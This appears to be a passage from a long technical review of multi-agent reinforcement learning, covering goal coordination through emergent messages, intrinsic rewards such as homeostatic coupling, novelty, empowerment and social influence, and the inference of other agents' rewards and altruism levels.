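Another of their experiments makes that conclusion less certain. They trained agents with a centralised critic, which estimated the value of a situation from both agents' goals, observations and actions, while each policy still received only its own goal. These agents did slightly better than the both-goals agents. A third version, whose critic received both goals but only one agent's observations and actions, did just as well as those with the full critic. The both-goals agents' lower scores therefore seem to come from feeding both goals into the policy. Masquil and colleagues suggest that such a policy may need more tuning or be harder to learn. A policy that receives both goals must handle 441 combinations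 instead of 21 goals, and the tests use only the 21 combinations in which the goals match.

So the both-goals experiment probably understates how much agents could gain from knowing each other's goals. Infeasible episodes still seem to matter, because agents with a centralised critic did worse than agents that had trained on shared goals, even though the critic could recognise infeasible combinations. An experiment without individual goals also fits this explanation, since the share of goal combinations that the agents could satisfy at once fell from 25% to 7% and the gaps between the methods grew.

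The results with three landmarks should help settle the matter, but the main text describes them inconsistently. It first says that the differences between methods were "more pronounced" in the smaller room, and later that independent agents matched centralised ones there. The first description is probably a slip, because the appendix says that the differences in test performance were less pronounced, and the main text concludes that alignment matters more in complex environments. The appendix also says that training took about a tenth of the time. With three landmarks, any two cooperative goals share at least one landmark, so no combination is strictly impossible.

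Over many episodes in these experiments, both agents pursue the same 21 goals equally often and get the same rewards for them. But they rarely pursue the same goal in the same episode, and that alone was enough to lower their performance.

### Memory and learning progress

An agent that remembered its partner's recent movements might work out where the partner was going. Masquil and colleagues tested this by giving agents recurrent policies, which carry information from one step to the next. When these agents drew their goals independently, they did worse than any other group in the tests. When they trained on shared goals, they reached the maximum reward, so memory didn't prevent them from learning the task. Masquil and colleagues suggest that recurrent policies may be more sensitive to the noisy rewards of infeasible episodes, though a larger network or other tuning might help.

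They also tried a more sophisticated way of choosing goals. Learning progress is a form of intrinsic motivation that directs an agent towards goals at which its performance is changing. Each agent tracks its competence at every goal, which is its average reward over its last w attempts. Its learning progress LP(g) on goal g is its current competence minus its competence w attempts earlier. It then picks goal g with probability

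p(g) = ε/K + (1 − ε)|LP(g)| / Σ|LP|,

where K is the number of goals, the sum runs over all of them, and ε sets how often the agent ignores learning progress and picks at random. The absolute value directs the agent to goals that it is forgetting as well as those that it is learning. Masquil and colleagues hoped that both agents would master the easy individual goals first and then move on to the cooperative ones together.

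The independent agents did no better than before. Their estimates for individual goals looked much like those of single agents, but their estimates for cooperative goals were too noisy to guide the choice of goal. Suppose, for example, that an agent has a perfect policy for a cooperative goal but succeeds only when its partner's goal fits, which happens 14% of the time. It would succeed about three times in 20 attempts on average, but it could easily succeed once in one set of 20 and five times in the next. Its measured competence would then rise from 0.05 to 0.25, although it had learned nothing.

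This result surprised the project's planners. According to *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an account by the French research institute Inria of the project that funded the study, the original proposal expected learning progress to provide a general solution to non-stationarity. In practice, independent goal choice turned out to be the specific obstacle.

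### The Goal-coordination game

The centralised agents solved the problem only because someone outside the group chose their goals. Nisioti and colleagues wanted agents to align their goals themselves, and designed a procedure called the Goal-coordination game. It is based on the Naming Game, which Luc Steels used to study how agents could invent a shared vocabulary. Each agent has a table with one row for each of the 21 goals and one column for each of 30 messages. The messages have no meaning at first, and every entry starts at zero. Before each episode, the agents go through these steps:

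1. A random draw makes one agent the leader and the other the follower.
2. The leader draws a goal from its own goal-sampling distribution.
3. The leader looks at the row for that goal and sends one of the messages, favouring those with high entries.
4. The follower looks at the column for that message in its own table and picks a goal, again favouring high entries.
5. Both agents act, and each gets the reward for its own goal.

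After a batch of episodes, each agent moves the entries it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it earned with them. An entry therefore estimates the reward the agent can expect when it has a certain goal and has sent or received a certain message. The agents update their policies from the same episodes.

Suppose the leader wants landmarks 1 and 4 and sends message 7. If the follower picks the same goal, both can earn 1, and the entry for that goal and message rises in both tables. If the follower picks landmarks 2 and 3, at most one of them can succeed at that moment, so the entries tend to stay lower. Each agent picks options with probability proportional to exp(30 × entry), so even small differences steer the choice. If one goal's entry is 0.1 higher than the other 20, the follower picks that goal about half the time, and if it is 0.2 higher, about 95% of the time.

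Agents trained this way scored 0.9144 ± 0.0044 in the tests, which isn't clearly different from the centralised agents' 0.9166. They received lower rewards early in training because they had to learn the messages as well as the tasks. These two kinds of learning can hold each other back, since a correct message brings no reward until the policies can carry out the goal, and the policies get little useful practice until the messages match the goals. Updating the tables slowly helped, and the game failed at update rates above 0.5.

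The number of messages also mattered. With exactly 21, the agents sometimes learned a wrong association early on, which used up a message they needed for another goal and left at least two goals misaligned until the end of training. With 30, they had spare messages and could correct such mistakes. Increasing the number to 40 brought no further benefit.

Neither agent sees the other's reward, so the rewards are formally private. But a message that reliably brings the follower to the leader's current goal also reveals that goal. The follower loses nothing by acting on the message, because every cooperative goal gives it the same reward. An agent that valued some goals more than others might follow less readily.

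### The risky follower

The agents didn't always align their goals. When the leader announced an individual goal, the follower often chose a cooperative goal that included the leader's landmark, and went to the other landmark itself. Nisioti and colleagues call this the "risky follower". They compare it to buying sauce after hearing that your housemate will buy pasta. The sauce is of little use if the housemate forgets the pasta.

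The follower's choice depends on β. An individual goal gives a reward of 1/β and the follower can reach it alone, while a cooperative goal gives a reward of 1 if the leader does what it announced. The cooperative goal is worth the risk if the leader reaches its landmark with a probability above 1/β, which is 50% when β is 2 and 25% when β is 4. A leader that has reached its landmark also stays there, so the follower has time to reach the other one. Alignment fell as β rose, as the falling threshold suggests, but test performance hardly changed.

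A pair with a risky follower can earn more than a perfectly aligned pair. With three landmarks and β at 4, centralised agents can average at most 0.625 each per training episode, or 1.25 together. They get only 0.25 each when their shared goal is individual. In those episodes, a risky follower would get 1 while the leader still got 0.25, which would raise the pair's maximum average to 1.625. In training, agents that played the Goal-coordination game did earn more than the centralised maximum. When the researchers removed individual goals, the follower could no longer gain in this way, and alignment reached 100%.

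The agents aligned their goals because they were pursuing their own rewards, and they stopped when another choice earned them more reward. In this case the leader lost nothing, because the follower's goal included the leader's. Nisioti and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour is desirable, since that depends on what the agents are for.

### Beyond two agents with the same list

These experiments support a narrower claim than Inria's conclusion that communication is the mechanism that makes independent goal choice compatible with cooperation. The half-aligned agents earned nearly the full test reward without exchanging any messages, because someone else matched their goals half the time. The agents could also have matched their goals themselves by using a shared random seed, as in the earlier work on common knowledge. Both drew uniformly from the same list of goals, so the same random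 number could have picked the same goal for each.

Messages would be more useful if the agents represented their goals differently, because each agent learns its own table and never needs to know the other's goal codes. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that robots from different manufacturers could coordinate this way. Their experiments didn't test this, since both agents used the same fixed list of goals. A follower whose list lacked the leader's goal would have no row for it in its table, so no message could lead it to choose that goal.

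Coordination is also harder in larger groups. Two agents can settle permanently who goes to which landmark, but if each agent has many possible partners, a habit that suits one partner may clash with another's. Nisioti and colleagues expect that specialisation will no longer be the best strategy in such groups, and that policies will need memory and access to the messages themselves. Inria still lists larger populations and richer sets of goals as open problems.

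Later studies have mostly addressed related questions. Bornemann and colleagues, in work that Inria describes from the same project, trained decentralised agents on randomly generated sets of linked tasks. The agents learned to explore cooperatively without any explicit incentive, and could handle task structures twice as deep as those they had trained on. However, the environment supplied the tasks. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, replaced hand-designed rewards with a goal and trained agents to maximise the probability of reaching it. All the agents received the same goal, so they didn't have to align their choices of goal. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that sets its own tasks, but doesn't study it alongside other agents.

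*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) argues that most multi-agent research still fixes the objective before the agents enter the environment. It discusses three recent systems without a single fixed task and finds that each relies on an external measure of success, such as benchmark scores or completed deliveries. Nisioti and colleagues' agents choose freely among their goals during training, but the researchers wrote the list of goals and set the reward for each one.

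## Which internal rewards lead agents to help or hinder one another?

Many internal rewards measure how far an agent's energy is from a set point, how unfamiliar its surroundings are, or how much it can control. Unlike the rewards in the navigation experiments, they involve no list of goals. None of them depends directly on how well another agent is doing. An agent with such a reward helps another only if helping happens to raise its own reward, or if a designer ties the two agents' rewards together.

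### Homeostasis

A homeostatic reward is the reduction in an agent's distance from its set point. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write it as

rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

where the drive D measures the distance from the set point and β is a scaling constant. An agent loses reward as it gets hungry and wins it back by eating. With a discount factor γ, its rewards add up to

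β[D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)].

The agent therefore does best by keeping its future drives low. It gains nothing by starving itself first so that it can eat later.

The first environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The Partner can't act. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

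Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the Possessor, 20 times each. In the coupled versions, the Possessor's drive was its own plus half of the Partner's:

| Version | Observes the Partner's energy | Coupled to the Partner's drive | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, without knowing when the Partner needs it |
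| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner's energy is low |

An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Passing food to a hungry Partner therefore lowers the coupled drive by about 1.47. It also gives the Possessor a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raises its own drive by 0.29 on average. Without coupling, passing food carries the same risk but brings the Possessor no reward, so it does best to eat, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. Letting the Partner starve ends the episode, but a well-fed Possessor has no further reward to lose. If it got a reward for every step it survived, even a selfish Possessor would have a reason to feed its Partner.

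In the second environment, food is at one end of a row of five cells and the Partner is trapped at the other, so the Possessor has to carry food across to feed it. Energy falls by 0.003 per step, and a meal adds 0.1. The drive is the square of the energy's distance from its set point of 0. Again, only coupled Possessors fed the Partner. With a coupling of 0.5, they still favour themselves. For example, ignoring carrying time, a Possessor with an energy of −0.2 lowers the combined drive more by eating than by feeding the Partner, unless the Partner's energy is below −0.35.

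In the third environment, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can gather, eat and share food. An agent can't move if its energy falls below −0.7, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. Accidents occasionally lower an agent's energy to −0.7, after which its partner has about 300 steps to bring food. Agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled, even though a selfish agent could have a reason to keep its partner alive, because it might later need rescuing itself.

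Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, had already found this pattern in all three environments. But only the Possessor acted in the first two, and in the third the agents shared network weights and experience, so these experiments don't show whether agents that learn separately would come to help each other.

The coupling also requires information about the partner's internal state. The simulation at first supplied this information directly, but Yoshida and Man removed that access in the 2025 paper. Instead, a fixed random network converted each agent's energy into five numbers, which the agent displayed much as a face might express hunger. The Possessor learned to decode its own display and then applied the same decoder to the Partner's.

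In the row of cells, Possessors that observed the Partner without coupling kept both agents alive for about 350 steps on average, close to the 333 steps an unfed Partner would take to starve from its set point. Coupled Possessors with a trained decoder kept both alive for 2,147 steps, or more than 2,600 if they also observed the Partner's display or its decoded energy. Coupled Possessors with an untrained decoder kept both alive for between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, with wide variation between runs. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this result and don't yet have a full explanation.

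This method works because both agents express their energy in the same way and have the same set point. Two robots with unrelated internal rewards would differ in both, so a decoder that one robot trained on its own data could misread the other's needs.

### How strong the coupling has to be

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, studied a simpler agent that plans with hand-written rules and doesn't learn. Its distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set point. A coupled agent plans as though its distress were

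d(self) + λd(other),

where λ is the strength of the coupling.

In a one-step task, a Possessor with an energy of 0.55 and a Partner with 0.20 have one item of food between them. If the Possessor eats the food, it ends with 0.79 and the Partner with 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends with 0.54 and the Partner with 0.44. Because the food adds the same amount to either agent's energy, the Possessor passes it only if λ, the weight it gives the Partner's distress relative to its own, is above about 0.91.

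In a longer task, the Possessor has 18 steps to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to the Partner at the other. With coupling, it delivered the food at step 9. Coupling lowered the Possessor's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the Partner's from 0.02 to 0.27, so helping raised their combined energy in this task.

Sanyal then disabled parts of the coupled agent to see which ones it needed in order to help. Switching off the coupling stopped the helping in both tasks, and so did replacing the Partner's energy with an incorrect value. A sham change that left the coupling intact had no effect. Helping therefore depended on both the coupling and accurate information about the Partner.

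Coupling did not always lead the Possessor to help the Partner. When living and moving used little energy, a λ of 0.25 was enough for the Possessor to help in the corridor. When they used a medium or high amount of energy, the Possessor failed to rescue the Partner at every tested λ, up to 1. Sanyal repeated each test under 64 random seeds, but the tasks contain no randomness, so the repetitions add no statistical evidence.

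As Sanyal acknowledges, an agent with λ = 0 could not have helped, because in this design the Partner's energy can affect the agent's choices only through λ. The result doesn't rule out agents that observe a partner's need and help for another reason, such as expecting a favour in return.

Sanyal also argues that coupling differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare, because the partner's distress acts through the agent's own regulation. In both cases, though, the agent's score can improve when its partner recovers, so coupling works by making the agents' rewards diverge less. If each of two agents minimises its own drive plus w times the other's, their rewards are identical at w = 1, but at w = 0.5 they can still disagree about who should eat first.

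### Novelty and curiosity

Besides counting visits, an agent can measure novelty by distance. One such reward is

r = log(d + 1),

where d is the distance between the current observation and one of its nearest neighbours among the agent's earlier observations in the episode. An agent on its own with this reward spreads out and explores. Several agents with separate memories may explore the same places, because a room that one agent has already searched is still new to the others. If two agents each visit 50 of 100 rooms at random, they cover only 75 rooms between them on average.

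Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, used this reward as a baseline and tested an alternative that takes teammates into account:

rᵢ = log p(oᵢ | o₋ᵢ) − log p(õᵢ | o₋ᵢ).

Here oᵢ is agent i's current observation and o₋ᵢ is what its teammates observe. The counterfactual õᵢ is agent i's previous observation, which stands in for what it would have seen if it had stayed inactive. The difference is meant to isolate the agent's contribution to the team's exploration.

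The algorithm estimates these likelihoods by counting similar observations in memory, using the team's joint observations to set how close a match must be. The formula gives an agent a larger reward for an observation that fits better with what its teammates see. But the algorithm reverses the sign of the difference before converting it into a positive reward, so it gives more for observations with fewer matches. An agent that moves from an observation with four matches to one with a single match gets 1.37, compared with 0.29 for the opposite move. The agents' actual reward therefore seems closer to a novelty bonus than the paper's explanation suggests.

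Aydeniz and colleagues tested the rewards on simulated rovers that had to observe distant points of interest. A point counted only if enough rovers observed it at the same time, and the team received its reward at the end of the episode. The hardest version had one point, and every rover in a team of three to six had to be there. Rovers with the baseline reward failed to observe it and clustered in the same areas, while those with the counterfactual reward learned to reach it together.

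When there were two points and half of a team of six to ten agents had to meet at one, the baseline did moderately well but worse than the counterfactual reward. Combining the two rewards sped up learning in some settings. The best weight for the baseline reward was 0.5 where it did moderately well alone and 0.1 where it failed. The counterfactual reward also did better in three games where three cooperating agents faced an adversary.

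Some of this success depended on information about the task. In the rover experiments, the algorithm multiplied the intrinsic reward by a point's value when a rover came close enough to observe that point. All agents also received a team reward and trained with a centralised critic. Agents with private rewards could still calculate the counterfactual reward, but they would have to share their observations.

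### When exploration disrupts teamwork

Novelty rewards can also lead an agent away from a task its partners need it for. If four agents are carrying a package on a rod and one leaves to explore, the package falls and the others' reward drops, although they have done nothing differently. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, argue that partners mistake such a drop for a failure of their own policies and stop coordinating.

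The usual method adds the two rewards together and maximises

J(task) + βJ(intrinsic),

where each J is an expected discounted total and β is the weight of the intrinsic reward. Son and colleagues tested three weights in a task where two groups of four agents had to swap sides through a corridor wide enough for two. A weight of 0.1 worked well, but both 0.02 and 1 gave worse results. With too little exploration, agents may keep heading straight for their goals and collide at the entrance. With too much, they may neglect the task.

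Their own method, EFXplorer, maximises intrinsic reward on the condition that the team's task performance doesn't fall below its previous level. Each agent has an exploration budget z, which is a target for its total intrinsic reward. At each step, the algorithm compares two quantities:

min{task advantage, expected intrinsic reward − remaining budget}.

The task advantage measures how much better the agents' joint action is for the task than their previous policy's average. The update follows the task when this advantage is the smaller quantity, and follows the intrinsic reward otherwise. A joint action that harms the task therefore can't earn a good score just because it leads somewhere new. The algorithm then adjusts the budgets towards the intrinsic rewards from a successful episode, or leaves them unchanged if no episode beat the task's reference level.

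Son and colleagues compared EFXplorer with standard methods and with methods that reward entropy, diversity or influence. Averaged over five training runs, EFXplorer improved task returns in three families of simulated tasks. It worked less well with a fixed budget. A budget of zero suppressed exploration, and a very high one disrupted coordination.

Performance also depended on what information was used to measure novelty. EFXplorer rewards an agent for reaching states that are far, in travel time, from those it has visited in the episode. It did best when it measured this distance using the agent's own state, such as its position. When it used the agent's full observation, a teammate's movement could make a familiar place look new. Using the team's joint state also lowered performance, because distances are harder to estimate in such a large space.

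EFXplorer relies on a shared task reward to decide whether agents are exploring too much. An agent with a private reward could check only that its own performance hadn't fallen. Its exploration might then harm its partner without the algorithm detecting it.

An older experiment shows that novelty rewards can distract agents even when they all receive the same one. In *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019) trained four agents to surround prey in a long grid. Prey was worth 5 at the bottom and 10 at the top, but half of all upward moves failed. Each agent estimated how unfamiliar the situation was, and all four received the highest estimate as a bonus so that their incentives would not diverge.

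The bonus sped up learning but stopped the agents from finding the best policy. Böhmer and colleagues attribute this to unreliable estimates, which kept distracting the agents when their policies should have settled. They then gave the bonus only to a central controller, which ran half of the training episodes. The four agents learned from all the episodes but received only the reward for catching prey. With this change, the agents learned even faster and found the best policy.

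### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Belikov gives the formula

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the agent's action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in state s. The mutual information I is the number of bits that the action reveals about the next state. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. It is 2 bits in the middle of a grid with four possible moves, and 1 bit in a dead end where three of the moves leave the agent in place.

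An agent acting alone with this reward tends to move to places where it has many options and can predict the results, and it may get stuck there. Belikov gives the example of an agent that keeps flipping a switch with many settings because the switch responds reliably and offers plenty of control.

When two agents want to control the same thing, one can gain control by taking it from the other. Suppose a dial has eight settings. An agent with sole use of it has 3 bits of empowerment. If two agents each choose a setting at random at every step, and the dial follows one of them with equal probability, each agent's action provides only about 0.78 bits of information about the result. If one agent shut the other out of the room, it would regain its 3 bits and leave the other with no control over the dial. An agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to do this, even though its reward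 contains no preference for harming the other agent.

With two dials, each agent could keep one to itself and have 3 bits of empowerment. Belikov calls this territorial partition. The agents avoid conflict, but they have no reason to do anything more useful than turn their dials. Belikov also notes that an agent can retain a lot of control if the others behave predictably or submissively. An agent that maximises empowerment might therefore benefit from limiting what its partners do.

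Communication can raise both agents' empowerment without making either more useful. In Belikov's example, one agent sends a random message and the other gives a predictable reply. The sender's choice fully determines the reply, so with 16 possible messages the sender has 4 bits of control. By taking turns, both agents can earn the maximum reward from meaningless messages. If replies use up energy, however, an agent might stop answering, which would save its own energy but leave its partner without that control.

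### Social influence

A reward for social influence pays an agent for affecting what others do. Son and colleagues describe a line of research, including work by Jaques and colleagues in 2019, that measures influence by mutual information. In its simplest form, the reward could be

I(A₁; A₂ | s),

the number of bits that agent 1's action reveals about agent 2's next action in state s. On its own, an agent has nobody to influence and gets no reward.

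Rewarding an agent for how much its action reveals about a partner's choice doesn't distinguish help from obstruction. Suppose a robot can see which of two corridors is clear, and each is clear half the time. If it points to the clear corridor and its partner always follows the signal, its action reveals 1 bit about the partner's choice. If it instead blocks one of the corridors at random and the partner always takes the other, its action again reveals 1 bit. The robot earns the same reward in both cases, but the partner benefits only in the first. Deception would earn less if the partner ignored misleading signals, but blocking would still earn the full reward because the partner can't walk through a blocked corridor.

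Later work combined influence with other rewards. COIN (2023), for example, adds rewards for both influence and curiosity. When Son and colleagues used it as a baseline for EFXplorer, COIN achieved lower task returns. They argue that such added rewards can dominate learning and destabilise teammates, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the problem came from influence rather than curiosity. For future work, Yoshida and Man suggest a different use of influence, in which agents that successfully regulate themselves gain influence and improve the well-being of others.

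### Groups without a shared objective

Most of these experiments gave the agents a common task or tied one agent's reward to another's. Belikov asks whether a group could organise itself if each agent had only its own intrinsic reward, using as a model the living body, in which cells communicate, specialise and form larger structures.

Belikov doesn't expect empowerment alone to make agents cooperate. Several agents could treat themselves as one larger agent and maximise their joint empowerment, but they won't necessarily do so when each maximises its own. Individual empowerment might lead to organism-like cooperation, or to competition, domination or an end to communication. The article supports these possibilities with small worked examples and comparisons with biology.

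Complex multicellular organisms appeared long after the first life, possibly billions of years later. Belikov takes this delay as a sign that adaptive cells and local communication were not enough. Cells also had to stick together, take on different functions and develop ways to limit conflict. The analogy between cells and agents has limits, since the cells in a body share nearly all their genes, while separately designed agents may have nothing comparable in common.

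The article proposes three experiments. The first would put agents in an environment with limited resources, so that an agent fixated on a switch would eventually run out of energy. Belikov expects agents that maximise empowerment to learn to recharge if low energy makes their actions less reliable. The second would connect recurrent agents, each with its own intrinsic reward, to see whether they adapt as a group. In the third, a single agent would learn to control its movements through exploration before pursuing goals.

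Belikov also proposes a shared channel that averages all the agents' messages and broadcasts the result:

gₜ = (m₁,ₜ + m₂,ₜ + … + m_N,ₜ)/N,

where mᵢ,ₜ is agent i's message at time t. The idea comes from hormones and from the chemical signals that bacteria use to coordinate. Such a channel could carry a signal across a large group without the delays and errors that build up when agents pass it from neighbour to neighbour. But an average also hides who needs help. If one agent in a hundred reports an energy of 0 and the rest report 1, the channel broadcasts 0.99. A group in which every agent has an energy of 0.99 would produce the same signal.

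## Can agents find out each other's rewards by watching or asking?

To help a partner, an agent needs some information about what the partner needs. If the partner doesn't display this, the agent can try to infer the partner's reward from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. But many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

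### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose a robot moves between a dock and a yard, with a discount factor of 0.9. Here are two rewards it might have:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | 1 | 1 |
| Go from the dock to the yard | 0 | 1.8 |
| Go from the yard to the dock | 0 | −2 |
| Stay in the yard | 0 | −0.2 |

The second reward is highest for leaving the dock, but the robot does best to stay there under either reward. In both cases, staying forever is worth 10, while leaving and coming straight back is worth 8.1. The values match because the second reward's −2 for returning, discounted by one step, cancels its 1.8 for leaving.

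The second reward comes from applying potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, to the first. This method assigns each state s a number φ(s) and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for −φ of the starting state, which no action can change. In the example, φ is 0 for the dock and 2 for the yard.

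An observer who picked the wrong one of the two rewards would still predict the robot perfectly until the environment changed. Suppose the gate between dock and yard jams, so that a robot trying to leave stays where it is. The robot still does best to sit at the dock under the first reward, but under the second it does best to push at the gate forever, if that reward still gives 1.8 for each attempt to leave.

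### What other agents add to the problem

In a game, an agent's choices reveal only how it compares its own actions. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Subtracting 4 from its payoff whenever the other player cooperates leaves both gains unchanged, so it behaves the same way. But if both players' payoffs change like this, mutual cooperation gives each of them −1 and mutual defection still gives each of them 1, so they no longer gain anything by cooperating.

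Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that behaviour can reveal an agent's payoffs only up to a term that depends solely on the other agents' actions. An observer does not need this term to predict play in the same game. But the term includes how much the agent cares about what the others do, which a partner hoping to strike a bargain would most want to know. The agent might reveal some of this information if it tried to influence its partner's later behaviour.

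An observer who sees only one fixed pattern of play may learn even less about rewards. Suppose a ranger patrols a river on half of all nights, chosen at random, and a poacher's average reward for going there is 1. The poacher might get 1 every night, or 4 on nights without a patrol and −2 on patrol nights. No amount of data from this schedule can distinguish these two cases. If the ranger patrolled every night, a poacher with the first set of rewards would still come, while one with the second would stay at home.

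Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove that in some games an observer who sees only the responses to one fixed policy can't reliably find a good policy of its own, even with unlimited data. They propose that a leader probe the follower by repeatedly committing to a policy, observing the response, and choosing the next policy to reveal as much as possible about the follower's reward. The leader's expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, so four times as many responses halve it. No method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated anti-poaching task, probing roughly matched or beat methods that learned from a fixed expert.

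The proof covers two players in a game whose state doesn't change. The leader must know how noisy the follower's choices are and which features the follower's reward depends on. The follower must also respond to each policy in turn without looking ahead. A poacher who knew the ranger was studying him could violate this last condition by staying away from the river for a month to get a better schedule later.

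Other researchers estimate a set of possible rewards instead of a single one. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, work out how fast an observer can estimate all the payoffs that fit observed equilibrium play. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also estimates a set of rewards, for Markov games whose data don't determine a single one.

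### An agent's own reward, or concern for others?

A chef who leaves the only pot free may have no use for it, or may want a colleague to have it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate these motives. In their model, agent i in a group of n agents acts on the effective reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (the average of the other agents' intrinsic rewards),

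where rᵢ is its own intrinsic reward, which depends on the state and its own action. The weight λᵢ is its altruism level. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 values their average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ gains from harming them. If every agent has λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all have the same effective reward.

The theory assumes that the agents have reached a noisy equilibrium, in which each chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the action's long-run value given the others' policies, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat this equilibrium as unique for given rewards, but some games have more than one. For example, if two players each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, there are three such equilibria once β exceeds 2. Their argument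 about what an observer can learn starts from the observed policies, so it probably still holds when there are several equilibria.

An observer watching a single group can recover the intrinsic rewards only up to shaping, even if it knows every altruism level. Watching a second group helps, as the jammed gate did, because new partners behave differently. The same action then leads to different states, and a false reward that fitted the first group may not fit the second.

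The observer doesn't know the shaping numbers φ(s) for either group, so with |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns. The rank condition requires that the only shaping consistent with both groups adds the same number to every state. The dock robot meets this condition if one partner leaves the gate open and another holds it shut. If both partners treated the gate the same way, the observer would learn nothing new from the second.

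If every agent appears in two groups that meet this condition, the observer can recover all the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, and the altruism levels exactly. One extra agent is enough to form these groups. For example, if chefs 1, 2 and 3 work in pairs, each chef appears in two of the three pairs. Chef 1 might leave the pot free when working with a colleague who loves cooking, but use it when working with one who doesn't care about cooking. Concern for the colleague explains this behaviour better than a dislike of the pot.

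### Testing the altruism model

Villin and Dimitrakakis built two Bayesian methods, which start with a prior over rewards and update it from recorded behaviour. The direct method computes the noisy equilibrium for each candidate reward and checks how well that equilibrium predicts the recorded behaviour. The policy-oriented method first estimates the agents' policies, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to a noisy best response to the others. This second method needs much less computation and doesn't assume that the agents have reached equilibrium.

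They first tested the methods on random Markov games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents were available, which gave four possible groups. Every method got 200 recorded runs of 1,000 steps, which the multi-group methods split between the groups. In the table, an altruism error of 1 is what random guessing would give:

| Method | Groups | Altruism error | Reward error (best method = 1) |
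|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented | 4 | 0.024 | 1 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Policy-oriented | 1 | 0.352 | 7.3 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 1.8 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 23 |
| MAAIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 24 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted MAMQL and MAAIRL, two earlier methods for inferring several agents' rewards, to the altruism model. They gave both the true β but records from only one group, so the fairest comparison is with the new methods' single-group results. The new methods still do better there, but by a smaller margin. The direct method did surprisingly well with one group, which in theory isn't enough. Its prior favours rewards near zero, which may have helped it choose well among the rewards that fitted the data. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where its performance declined as the data grew.

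The second test used a small simulated kitchen based on the game Overcooked. One chef got a reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking, and one for both. All three were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. Each method inferred the chefs' rewards from 1,000 recorded runs, then controlled an artificial partner for one of the chefs. The researchers set the partner's altruism level anywhere from −8 to 8.

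With records from all three pairs, the policy-oriented method behaved almost exactly like a partner that knew the true rewards. Its error in the chef's resulting welfare was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when it had records from one pair, 0.450 for MAMQL and 0.548 for a method that copied recorded behaviour. When the researchers made the MAMQL partner more altruistic, the chef's welfare didn't improve and sometimes fell. An agent that wants to help can do harm if it has misread its partner's reward, and making it more altruistic doesn't correct the misreading.

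### When the observed agents don't know each other's rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume in their model that the observed agents already know one another's intrinsic rewards. They call this reasonable for familiar individuals, and explain that otherwise the agents' behaviour would change as they learned about each other. The assumption doesn't hold for agents whose rewards are private.

Suppose a chef has an altruism level of 0.8 but knows only that its partner's reward is either r or −r. If the true reward is r and the chef gives it probability p, the chef expects its partner's reward to be (2p − 1)r, and so acts as though its altruism level were 0.8(2p − 1). At p = 0.5 it looks entirely selfish, and at p = 0.75 it looks half as altruistic as it is. Below 0.5, it looks hostile. As the chef learns about its partner's reward, an observer would see its apparent altruism change even though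 its actual level stayed at 0.8.

Adding more groups wouldn't fix this. The method assumes that each agent has the same altruism level in every group, but an agent knows some partners better than others, so its apparent level would vary with the group it is in.

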